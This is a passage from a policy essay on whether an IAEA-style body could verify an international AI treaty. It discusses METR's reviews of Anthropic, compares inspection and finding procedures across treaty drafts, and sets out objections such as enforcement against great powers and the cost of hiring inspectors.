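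The review also shows that current arrangements fall far short of treaty inspection. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

In November, METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, with much wider access than in its previous assessment. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, because it could have helped competitors. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) gives the evaluators' main conclusions and a table of which kinds of important evidence they could and could not discuss. The evaluators also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several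 plausible interpretations. Readers must therefore trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, as member states must when the IAEA relies on intelligence it cannot show them.

In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A treaty body could likewise face a state that has probably exceeded a limit but probably not created any immediate danger. If the treaty defines a breach as exceeding the limit, the body should report the breach and let the council weigh the danger.

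### Choices in the design

| Question | IAEA | Scher and colleagues | Andersson Sundén and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can start an inspection of a suspected site? | The Secretariat's request, with the Board's backing if the state refuses a special inspection | Consensus of the Executive Council | An automatic alarm or a state's request |
| Who makes the finding? | The Board, usually by simple majority | The Executive Council | Not specified |
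| Is refusing access a breach? | Yes, if the IAEA was entitled to it | Yes, since the state must open the site within 24 hours | Not specified |
| Must the case go further? | Disputed | No, the Council chooses the measures | Not specified |

**Technical and political findings.** An advantage of the IAEA's division of labour is that when the Board delayed action on Iran, everyone could still read what the inspectors had found. Its weakness is that nobody has clearly settled who decides whether the facts amount to non-compliance. An AI treaty could require the technical staff to say whether each fact, if true, breaks a particular article, and leave the council to decide on the response. Governments could still reject the staff's conclusion, but they would have to do so openly.

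The draft by Scher and colleagues gives the technical staff a smaller role. The staff must pass everything they collect to the United States and China, which each make their own assessment. This may be the only arrangement the two countries would accept, but other members would have less reason to trust a finding that two rivals had negotiated. Inspections also need the Council's consensus, and the article makes no exception for inspections of Council members, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory.

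In the Syrian case, the IAEA's phrase "very likely" left some delegates uneasy. A treaty could define such phrases in advance, for instance by setting "very likely" at 90% or above, and specify how much confidence each kind of finding requires. Extra monitoring might require only a probable breach, while sanctions would require more certainty. Numbers can give a false impression of precision, especially when analysts have few earlier cases to learn from, but they would at least let a council see whether it disagreed with the staff about the evidence or about how much evidence was enough.

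North Korea's refusal to give inspectors access in 1993 led to a non-compliance finding within weeks. The argument for making refusal a separate ground for a finding is even stronger for AI, because inspectors who arrived late would find no equivalent of the particles that nuclear material leaves at a site. The treaty would have to define refusal. A company may have good reasons to keep inspectors away from customers' data, so the rules would need an equivalent of managed access and someone with the authority to decide quickly whether a restriction goes too far.

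With an automatic trigger for inspections, no director or government would have to make an accusation. The staff would have to set the threshold carefully, because a body that sent inspectors after every false alarm would soon lose support. The body could also automatically report to the council that a question is still open, with little risk.

Automatic punishment is much harder to defend. In the invented case, a gap of three standard deviations still left the odds about even. The consequences could also be far more serious than sanctions. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets a state act on "credible evidence" against a suspected superintelligence project, with military strikes as a last resort, before the Council makes a finding. The Council reviews the action afterwards. The draft sets short deadlines in the hope that states will wait for a ruling, which makes a quick and reliable technical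 report more important.

### The case against an IAEA for AI

Many specialists reject the comparison. Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) reported that Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy considers an AI version of the IAEA unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control. This objection applies more to software than to the chips needed for the largest models, which are expensive and come from few manufacturers. But counting chips will matter less if developers learn to build dangerous models with far fewer of them.

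A second objection is that governments do not agree on the danger. Wasil points out that the IAEA was founded after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons could do. Experts still dispute whether and when AI might cause a comparable catastrophe. Without more agreement, states are unlikely to let foreign inspectors into their most valuable data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* concedes that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes may stop verification before any technical limit does.

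An AI treaty would be hardest to enforce against the United States and China, which have the leading AI developers and are best able to ignore it. Most nuclear non-compliance findings have concerned states with modest power. Wasil describes how Russia protected Syria in the Security Council after the body that oversees the chemical weapons ban found Syria in violation. That body opened no official investigation when the United States accused Russia itself of using chemical weapons in Ukraine.

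Hiring inspectors would be difficult too. The Uppsala researchers estimate that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The body would need people who understand the newest systems, and the companies they inspected would want to hire them.

These are good reasons not to copy the IAEA as a whole, and few of the proposals do. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new organisation that borrows more from the chemical weapons inspectorate, which has long dealt with private industry, and from the global sensor network that detects nuclear tests. Krawec takes no position on an IAEA for AI and asks only which of the IAEA's tools would work. Wasil still values inspectors whom many governments trust, even if the great powers decide what to do with the results. He adds that an AI agreement might need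 to last only until researchers learn how to control advanced systems.
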